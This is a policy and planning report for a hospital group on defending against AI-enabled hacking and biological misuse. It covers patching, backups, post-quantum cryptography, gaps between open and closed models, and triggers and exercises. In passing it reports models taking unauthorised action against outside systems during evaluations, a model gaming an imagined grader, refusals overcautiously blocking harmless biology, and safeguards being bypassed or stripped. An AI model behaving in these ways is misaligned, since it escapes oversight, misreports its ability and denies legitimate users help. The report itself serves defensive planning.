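This advice is nearly the same as it was before AI could hack, partly because the agencies write for everyone, including organisations that never followed the earlier version. It is also still mostly right, because an AI model breaking into a network has to use the same ways in as a person. A higher capability level mainly changes how fast each defence has to work and how much a hospital should rely on it. Monitoring only during office hours was a reasonable way to save money when attackers worked by hand for weeks, but it is a poor one when an attack takes a night. Patching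 loses some of its value when exploits appear before patches, while disconnected backups and closed services remain as useful as before.

The agencies have also changed their assumptions about timing. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, no longer considers it safe to assume that attackers "will lag frontier capabilities by many months" (iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). The warning is consistent with planning around the shorter measurements of that lag. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in August and named hospitals among the likely targets. Some of these companies sell the recommended remedies.

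### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

New AI capabilities did change the official advice on encryption, or at least its deadlines. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and a computer check that an update comes from its manufacturer. It depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common methods, so the US standards body NIST has published post-quantum standards that rest on different mathematics.

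On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the post-quantum standards are unaffected. But both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

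*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order this year had already brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. Plans this long also tend to fall behind schedule. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that federal auditors had found agencies failing to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have many engineers and still haven't finished, so their schedule doesn't show what a hospital can manage.

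The usual start-date calculation also needs another term here. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could decrypt later. For information that has to stay secret:

latest start date = date attackers can decrypt it − lead time − time it must stay secret

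Suppose attackers could decrypt today's traffic in 2035, a hospital needs three years to switch to encryption they can't break, and its patient records must stay secret for 20 years. The hospital should have started switching in 2012. It can't protect traffic that someone has already copied, but each month earlier it finishes protects another month of records.

The new standards may also need replacing one day. Earlier in the same week, Anthropic had published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method poses no practical threat but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. A hospital can prepare for a replacement by buying equipment whose cryptography the manufacturer can update. DiMolfetta reports that some equipment bought today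 may be impossible to secure later. Because a scanner may stay in use for 15 years, the purchasing rule is urgent even without an immediate threat.

The rest can go more slowly. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to move quickly. The head of the NCSC advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and most others to take a measured approach. A hospital has sensitive data, but ransomware gangs rarely need to break encryption to get at it. Much of the switch to post-quantum cryptography will also come through suppliers' updates. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other large companies backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).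 The hospital's own job is to list where it uses public-key cryptography, ask suppliers when they will switch, and begin with connections that carry patient records.

### A plan for the hospital group

The numbers in this example are invented, but a real hospital could replace them with its own. The group runs four hospitals and 20 clinics and has:

- 5,000 office computers, which get browser updates after ten days on average
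- 600 servers, and 90 services that face the internet and get urgent fixes after 21 days
- 2,400 networked medical devices, of which 300 no longer have a manufacturer's support
- daily backups that are always connected to the network, and no record of a full restoration
- six security staff who work office hours and can spend half their time on new projects
- $3 million for extra security work up to the end of 2027

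The board approves the plan on 14 December 2026. By then, the latest start dates for most of the work have passed, so the group can no longer use the start-date formula to decide what to do first. Instead, it starts with whatever reduces the most risk per week of staff time. It also places purchase orders for slow projects immediately, because those projects mostly involve waiting for suppliers at first.

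#### Comparing two quick defences

Suppose the 90 internet-facing services have 12 urgent flaws a year, spread evenly, and attackers have an exploit one day after each fix comes out. The group currently takes 21 days to install a fix, so each flaw leaves it exposed for 20 days. That adds up to 240 days a year, counting overlapping periods separately.

| Choice | Urgent flaws per year | Days exposed per flaw | Total |
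|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Close 60 of the 90 services | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Patch within three days | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The group both patches faster and closes the services. Faster patching protects better against known flaws, but it doesn't help with unknown ones until someone publishes a fix. Closing the services removes two thirds of the targets even before then. It also leaves staff with a third as many urgent updates, which makes the three-day limit easier to keep during a patch wave.

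#### The dated list

| Work | Start | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close 60 internet-facing services | 14 December | 25 January 2027 | $60,000 |
| Install browser updates within a day and urgent fixes for internet-facing systems within three | 14 December | 25 January | $90,000 |
| Make disconnected backups, then test a full restoration | 14 December | First copy 25 January, test in March | $300,000 |
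| Introduce security keys for administrators and remote users, then all staff | 14 December | 25 January, then June | $250,000 |
| Buy round-the-clock monitoring, with automatic disconnection of office computers | 14 December | Mid-March | $700,000 |
| Separate the backups and medical devices, then the rest of the network | 14 December | Mid-April, then December | $750,000 |
| Require replaceable cryptography in new purchases and list where the group uses it now | January | Rule in January, list in June | $50,000 |
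| Replace 60 unsupported devices | January | December | $600,000 |
| Search the group's own software and settings with AI | February | April | $100,000 |
| Reserve for emergencies | | | $100,000 |

The first four items have to fit into the time the security staff have. Six people working half time can do four and a half person-months of work in six weeks. If each item takes one person a month, that leaves two weeks of one person's time to sign the monitoring contract and brief the company that will divide the network. The AI search waits until February because nobody will be free before then to fix what it finds.

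The March restoration test shows whether staff can realistically restore 20 servers a day. At that rate, restoring all 600 would take 30 days, but the hospitals can treat patients with paper records for only about three. The 40 servers that run patient records, laboratories and the pharmacy would take two days, provided staff know which they are and restore them first.

Until monitoring starts in March, the security staff take turns on call at night and weekends, and the group blocks remote logins by suppliers outside office hours. Both measures are tiresome, and the group plans to end them once the monitoring works.

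#### Risks the group accepts

Replacing all 300 unsupported devices at $10,000 each would use the whole budget. The group will replace 60 a year over five years, so 240 will still be in use at the end of 2027. From April, the remaining devices will be on separate networks, though a strong model may be able to get across. The group will first replace the devices whose failure would harm patients most, even if others are easier to attack.

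Supported medical devices will still go months without some updates, because installing an untested one could also harm a patient. Staff will keep using browsers that attackers can sometimes exploit before a fix exists. Someone may still steal patient records despite these defences, and backups can't undo the theft. The group also won't try to keep out a foreign intelligence service that makes the group a top priority.

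The group also accepts that its network will not be fully divided until December, eight to eleven months after open models will probably be able to take over a hardened network. If the board found another $500,000, it would probably be best spent on extra contractors to separate the medical devices before April. The same money would replace 50 of the 300 unsupported devices and leave the other 250 as exposed as before.

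## Planning for biological misuse, where defences take years

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon, and the hospital group would have to treat the victims. This threat needs different planning from ransomware. Ransomware gangs attack many organisations every year, so victims can learn from one another. Very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic, but one success could kill millions. The attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, none of which can be downloaded. The main defences take years to build and mostly depend on governments.

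ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that describes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly won't stop a state programme, which other states have to deter. Open models matter most for lone attackers and small groups, because a state can hire trained scientists.

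### How far open models trail in biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a baseline for the end of 2025. On its open-ended biology questions, PhD-level experts scored 38% and the best model scored about 60% higher, at roughly 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best model scored almost twice that. AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it based that figure on outside data about general ability.

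Frontier models have since moved further ahead of the experts. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, beat every expert score on the written tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" from earlier models and no clear improvement. Progress may have slowed, or the tests may have become too easy to show it. Either way, open models can now catch up with frontier models on these tests.

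The estimates of that gap are rough:

- LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the open model Kimi K3, from July 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. That is a lag of about five months, on the company's own tests of drug research and data analysis.
- SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which was citing TechCrunch.
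- SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead, possibly in general ability rather than biology.
- On a biology benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI, Kimi K3 got 74 attempts wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each got 56 wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the same month as Kimi K3, got 78 wrong.

The last result suggests no lag behind one leading developer, but Vals AI counts refusals as wrong answers, and closed models refuse more biology questions. LatchBio's result could also overstate Kimi K3's ability, because the model put much of its effort into working out what an imagined grader wanted, which might raise a test score without helping a real user.

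A planner should assume that open models lag proprietary ones by about four months, and treat that figure as a guess. The lag may grow, since NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that shortages of biological data will widen the gap between the two.

### What open models will answer

Open models also refuse less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

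SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open model refused fewer than half. Even a high refusal rate would offer little protection in an open model, because users can easily remove the refusals. Closed models have become harder to misuse. AISI needed ten minutes to get past one system's biology safeguards and more than seven hours for a system released six months later.

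Cautious models also refuse some harmless questions, which hinders honest researchers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless prompts in October and 57% in early November. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about preparing patient samples. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model answered it, and an expert graded both answers higher than the one from the older Claude Opus 5. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the example shows why a law-abiding biologist might switch to an open one.

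### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on written questions about problems in their own specialities. METR (2026) explains that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do practical work they couldn't otherwise do. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to find out, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants.

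This trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on a demanding virology procedure. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical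 task about 1.4-fold (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little and are unlikely to have tripled their chances.

Studies of work done on paper or on a computer found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. (This is not the Zhang who studied attackers.) AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of people with only the internet wrote a feasible plan, 54% would do so with AI, or 2.7 times as many.

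#### Why a written test score is weak evidence

A high score on a written test shows that a model can answer a well-posed question. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In Zhang's biology study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Neither written tests nor the trial covered obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or completing a whole project.

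Participants' lack of manual skill explains only part of the gap between scores and results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. The review found that 27 of the 60 who had requested materials used the wrong ones, and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

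A repeat with today's models might therefore find a larger effect. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the task they checked. AISI had not published the details by the end of 2025, so outsiders can't tell why the results differ. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) still describes the size of AI's effect as contested.

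*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence. Automation may also weaken that defence. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some breakdowns, and the work didn't test what a novice could do with it.

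Trials like Active Site's are the best evidence available, but they come too late to serve as a warning. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, almost eight months later. With open models lagging by four months, people could have downloaded comparable models before anyone read the results. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and urges AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

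### The defences and who can build them

| Defence | Who can build it | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers; governments can require it | Months for one supplier, 1–3 years for a law | Needs nearly every supplier to take part |
| Disease surveillance | Health agencies, hospitals and laboratories | 1–3 years | Gives a warning but doesn't stop an outbreak |
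| Protective equipment | Governments, hospitals and other employers | 3–18 months | Protects only people who have it and wear it properly |
| Cleaner indoor air | Building owners; governments can set standards | Weeks for portable filters, 2–5 years for a hospital, decades for most buildings | Does little against diseases that don't spread through the air |
| Faster vaccines and treatments | Governments, drug companies and regulators | 3–10 years to prepare, then months in each outbreak | Arrive after people have fallen ill |

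The lead times are planning assumptions, and a country that already has good laboratories or factories could move faster.

Screening is the only one of these defences that can prevent an attack. Researchers order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI makes screening harder, and SecureBio now tests whether models refuse to help people get past it. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when its outer layer of classifiers was off, though versions with full safeguards always did. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every time. Developers cannot repair a model this way once people have downloaded it, so DNA companies have to design their screening for customers whose AI will help them get past it.

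Surveillance means looking for unusual infections, for instance by testing sewage and samples from hospital patients. An early alarm is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a country that notices 12 days sooner has an eighth as many cases to deal with.

Protective equipment and clean air work before anyone has identified the disease. Many hospitals ran short of masks in 2020. Reusable respirators help prevent such shortages because hospitals can store them for years and each one replaces many disposable masks. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce how much airborne virus people breathe in, whether the virus is natural or not. The effectiveness of these defences, like that of offline backups, depends little on the attacker's skill.

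The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments have since set a target of 100 days, which they can meet only if factories, trial sites and basic vaccine designs are ready beforehand.

### Applying the start-date formula to hospital air

Suppose the hospital group wants to improve ventilation and filtering throughout its four hospitals, which will take three years. It first needs a capability statement that evaluators can test safely:

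With help from an AI model that anyone can download, people without laboratory training complete a set of harmless but difficult laboratory tasks at five times the rate of people with only the internet.

The fivefold threshold comes from a survey of 77 forecasters and experts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents linked a future finding of that size to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

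No published trial gives a date for this level, so the group has to try several. With no adoption delay, the start-date formula gives:

| Frontier model reaches the level | Latest start with a 4-month lag | Latest start with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
| December 2028 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| December 2029 | April 2027 | August 2027 |

A project that starts in December 2026 will finish in December 2029. With a four-month lag, it will be on time only if frontier models reach the capability in August 2029 or later. The estimate of the lag is doubtful, but this matters fairly little because doubling the lag moves the latest start date by only four months, while the unknown frontier date can move it by years. In the meantime, the group can buy portable filters and respirators, which takes weeks or months.

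Setting the adoption delay to zero is also harder to defend for biological misuse. A gang will almost certainly use a better hacking tool, but it's possible that nobody will use AI to start an epidemic in the next decade. There have been too few attempts to start one for anyone to estimate the delay.

The project doesn't have to depend on that forecast, though, because it also protects patients from natural disease. As an invented example, suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic and a 0.2% chance of a deliberate one, and either would cost $1 trillion. A defence that cuts the damage by a tenth is worth $2 billion a year against natural pandemics and $200 million against deliberate ones. If AI made deliberate pandemics five times as likely, the $200 million would rise to $1 billion. A deliberate pandemic could be much worse than a natural one, but if the defence costs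 less than $2 billion a year, this country should build it without waiting for evidence about AI.

### Removing dangerous biology from training data

Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these did much worse on tests of the removed subjects and equally well on unrelated tests.

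The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to this, whereas safeguards added after the main training have usually failed within a few dozen steps. Someone who downloads a filtered model therefore has to collect good material and train the model on it, instead of just switching off its refusals.

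The protection has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that it received in a prompt or found through a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times as large, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The study tested knowledge with written questions, which are a weak guide to laboratory ability whether or not a model has been filtered. 300 million tokens is also a small amount compared with the original training, so a well-funded group could train on more.

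A later study suggests that the method may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute about 7,000-fold. But those models were small too, and losing medical ability would make a real product much less useful. Developers would have to separate dangerous biology from useful biology, and AISI considers it unclear how precisely they can do that.

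Filtering training data still looks more promising for biology than for hacking, where Moonshot's removal of security data had little effect. The most dangerous biology is a narrower subject than programming. Governments could ask every developer of open models to filter it out. This would affect only future models, and one capable developer who declined would undo much of the benefit.

### What carries over from cyber security

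Capability statements also work for biology, but planners can't check them as easily as in cybersecurity. Security testers publish a lot about their ranges and benchmarks, while AISI withholds details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. A health ministry may be able to get a confidential briefing, but the hospital group has to rely on public summaries such as SecureBio's dashboard, which includes a biology index built the same way as Epoch AI's general index.

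In biology, the lag between closed and open models applies only to the information a model can provide. An open model that matches a closed one on written tests gives a novice similar advice, but it doesn't provide equipment or practice. Falling prices also matter much less than they do in hacking. DeepSeek's answer to the question about patient samples cost five cents, so the price of the AI is already trivial next to the cost of a laboratory.

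Counting back from an arrival date is still useful, mainly because it shows that work on slow defences has to start before the threat is proven. In cyber security, the hospital group can learn from the first attacks on other organisations and still have time to patch its own systems. But with a contagious disease, the first successful attack could reach its patients within weeks. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for preparing before AI makes a jump in biology like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking.

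Slowing the spread of the capability is also more useful here. Two or three extra years could let a country finish its screening law and stockpile respirators, whereas a few extra months rarely change what a hospital can do about ransomware. Vetting users is also more practical when most people who need the most dangerous knowledge work for institutions that can vouch for them.

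## Setting triggers and checking that the plan still holds

Developers released a strong open-weight model every month or two in 2026, too often for the hospital group to rewrite its plan each time. It can keep its capability statements unchanged and update only the evidence and dates. It also decides in advance which events will make it act before the next review.

### Triggers

AI developers already use capability thresholds as triggers for their own models. A model that reaches a threshold gets extra scrutiny or safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

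The hospital's triggers should combine a capability level with a stage of access, because the right response to a capability changes as it spreads. The hospital still had time to buy and build defences when a closed model first took over a hardened network, but once a downloadable model does the same, only actions that take days will help. Actions that take longer need a trigger at an earlier stage.

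| Trigger | Source to watch | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model breaks into a hardened network from the internet | The next version of AISI's Zero Energy range; developers' launch reports | Head of security | Recalculate all dates within a week and take any new spending to the next board meeting |
| An open developer publishes the weights of a model it calls its strongest | Hugging Face; developers' websites | Security analyst on duty | Allow no exceptions to the three-day patching limit, and test the model within a week |
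| The first downloadable model completes a hardened range, even once in ten attempts | AISI; the group's own tests | Head of networks | Within two days, block all traffic between clinics and hospitals that patient care doesn't need |
| A downloadable model turns half of new browser fixes into working exploits | Epoch AI; CAISI | Head of office computing | Within a week, limit computers that hold patient records to a list of approved websites |
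| A model that fits on one gaming card takes over a small test network | The group's own tests | Head of security | Within a month, close the clinics' remaining local servers |
| Attackers use AI to find an unknown flaw and exploit it against a hospital or supplier | National cyber security agency; suppliers | Operations director on duty | Disconnect the affected product within four hours and set the adoption delay to zero |

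The table has no trigger for taking over small networks, because downloadable models can already do that and work on the defences has begun. The plan's $100,000 reserve has to pay for the actions that the triggers set off, so the board approves the amounts beforehand. It might set aside $40,000 for the hardened-range trigger, $20,000 each for the browser and gaming-card triggers, and $20,000 for tests.

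Popularity is a poor trigger because an attacker needs only one copy of a model, however few other people download it. CAISI found, for example, that a month after its release, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

### The weeks before an official report

Triggers that depend on official tests are reliable but slow.

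| Model | Available from | Official result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, through Moonshot's service | 23 July, preliminary | 7 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June, as weights | 17 July | 31 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November, as weights | 8 December | About a month |
| GPT-6 Astra, on Zero Energy | About September, closed | 1 December | About three months |

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it nine days later. Anyone could use the model during those 31 days, while defenders had no official measurement of the danger it posed.

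Delays in testing closed models leave less time to prepare. A 31-day delay would take about a quarter of a four-month preparation window. A three-month delay, like the one before the Zero Energy result, would take three quarters of that window and leave only four months of a seven-month one. Mythos 5 came out in June, but AISI seems to have first published the model's results on the new ranges in December, in the same report as Kimi K3.1 Pro's. A hospital waiting for the Mythos 5 results would therefore have had no warning.

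Quick evaluations can also be less thorough. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results four days before the weights were due, but they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and they updated the page three weeks later. A hospital can use such a report to start preparing, but shouldn't use it to cancel anything.

The hospital should assume that a new open model has the next capability on its list until the model has been tested. If strong models kept arriving every month or two, and staff stayed on alert until an official report came out a month after each release, they would be on alert at least half the time. They would soon stop taking it seriously. If the group ran its own test within a week of each release, staff would be on alert between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

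A small team can test that quickly. In *Pentest Tests* (2026), raesene keeps a dated log of one fixed set of tests, in which an AI agent has 15 minutes to steal a cryptographic key from a badly configured cluster of computers. raesene added Claude Fable 5 one day after the model's release and Kimi K2.6 six days after its release. The log also includes two models that run locally, so it is a good template for the gaming-card trigger. Such short tests reveal little about an attack that lasts all night, so the hospital would add a longer test on a copy of a clinic's network filled with invented patient records.

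Ten failed attempts would not settle the question, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. Ruling out a rate of one in ten with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, which would cost about $1,200 in computing at $42 per attempt. The testers should use the same network and harness for every model, and keep the solution off the internet so that later models can't memorise it.

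#### Reading a developer's own claims

For the first few days, the developer's announcement may be the only evidence. Developers have both overstated and understated their models' abilities. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 higher at coding than CAISI later did, while Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but the model still matched Mythos 5. Other claims hold up better. Epoch AI, for example, did find that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend.

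A hospital can allow for this by taking cheap, reversible steps as soon as a developer announces a dangerous ability. If the developer instead says a model is safe or weak, the hospital can wait until someone else has tested it before changing anything.

An announcement is more useful if it gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the cost, and states whether the model finished the attack or only got partway. It should also state whether the flaws were newer than the model's training data and whether the safeguards were on. A strong general score is not enough, as The Decoder noted of Kimi K3.

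### Exercises and measured times

A plan that looks complete can still fail in a real crisis. Tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an invented crisis, test whether people know who decides what. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts them with CBEST, the Bank of England's testing programme, in which testers break into banks' live systems. The live tests found weaknesses in basic security, which a tabletop exercise can easily miss.

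The hospital needs both kinds. It can base the tabletop exercise on a request from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or the technology they share, at the same time (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). In the hospital's version, an attack begins on a Friday evening, the monitoring company is busy with other victims, and the nearest rival hospital can't accept ambulances because it is under attack too.

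For the technical exercise, authorised testers give the best current open model a good harness and let it attack the copied network. An open model is better for this than a closed one because attackers can use the same model and nobody can withdraw it. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), warns that EU institutions can't count on access to the leading closed models.

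The testers also have to contain the model. According to Martin, Bailey's warning followed evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI in which models took unauthorised action against outside systems. The copied network should therefore have no route to the internet or to the real hospital, and someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it.

The exercises should produce times that the board can compare with its targets:

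- **Patching.** An average can hide the dangerous cases. If staff patch 27 of the 30 remaining internet-facing services in one day and the other three in 21, the average is exactly three days and the target appears to be met. The board should ask for the slowest time.
- **Detection.** The clock runs from the model's first action to the moment someone or something cuts it off. A team that doesn't respond until morning is too slow.
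- **Recovery.** Staff restore the 40 most important servers from the disconnected backups and then check that a doctor can open a patient's record, all within the three days that the wards can work on paper.

### How often to review the plan

The review catches whatever the triggers missed. Its interval has to fit inside the lag, together with the delay before results come out and the time needed to act on them:

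longest interval = lag − publication delay − time to act

With a four-month lag, a one-month delay before publication and defences that take one month, reviews can be at most two months apart. A quarterly review isn't frequent enough. A result published the day after a review would wait three months for the next one, which, added to the month before publication, would use up the four-month lag and leave no time to put defences in place.

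A review every two months can be short. The group checks the dates, the triggers and the latest exercise times, and confirms that the people named in the plan still work at the organisation. It rewrites a capability statement only if the wording has proved unclear.

### What regulators and insurers do

Financial regulators come closest to doing this in public. The ESRB's July 2026 note covers a whole class of models and uses Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber only as examples, so it did not go out of date when their successors appeared. It includes three invented scenarios that a bank could use in an exercise, ranging from a local incident to the disruption of the whole financial system.

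Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST for more capable attackers. The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would handle several AI-related incidents at once. In July it started a forum where regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and institutions with access to advanced models share what they learn. A similar forum for hospitals could shorten the wait for test results.

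The Bank of England's large stress tests are slower. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the current one began in April 2026 and will produce findings in summer 2027. Open models could catch up with the frontier two or three times in that time. The test examines the failure of a cloud provider, and AI is not covered until the 2027 edition. That pace may suit a study of how the financial system is connected, but each bank still needs a faster review of its own.

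International exercises are less settled. The G7's cyber experts finished a joint exercise in May (Bank of Canada, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, 2026). In October the G7 announced tabletop exercises on AI, but these did not yet have a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). Insurers have relevant experience because the planned scenarios resemble cyber catastrophes they have modelled for years (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026).

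### How such plans fail

Most failures are visible before an attack, if somebody looks for them:

- A trigger has no budget. The sign is an action that begins with "seek approval for" or "explore options".
- No current test measures the level. The sign is an empty evidence column or a saturated benchmark. A trigger tied to a closed model finishing AISI's first two ranges, for example, was out of date by May 2026.
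- The plan names last year's model. A search of the document for "Mythos" finds it in the threat statements and not just in the dated evidence.
- Staff have completed a defence only on paper. The project list marks backups as done, but nobody can produce the date and duration of a full restoration.
- Staff ignore warnings after too many false ones. The log shows triggers that fired without the planned action following on time. The remedy is usually a cheaper action or a stricter trigger, because another reminder to be vigilant will be one more message to ignore.

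### A checklist for boards and auditors

Some of these questions come from official guidance. According to *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*, by the law firm Linklaters, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wants boards to be able to show who is responsible for work with frontier AI and how they learn of serious risks. New Zealand's NCSC, in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, tells leaders to ask for the results of the last tabletop exercise. An auditor should ask for a document or a demonstration in answer to each question.

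1. Could two people agree, from a published test result, whether each capability statement is true?
2. Does each defence have a start date worked out from the short end of the lag, and has work on the slow ones begun?
3. Does every trigger have a source, a named person with a deputy, a deadline and money already approved?
4. What will staff do between the release of a new open model and the first independent test?
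5. When did authorised testers last attack a copy of the network with a current open model, and what did staff fix afterwards?
6. What were the slowest patching time, the detection time and the full recovery time in the latest tests?
7. Has the group reviewed the plan within the past two months?
8. Which risks has the board accepted, and who signed for them?
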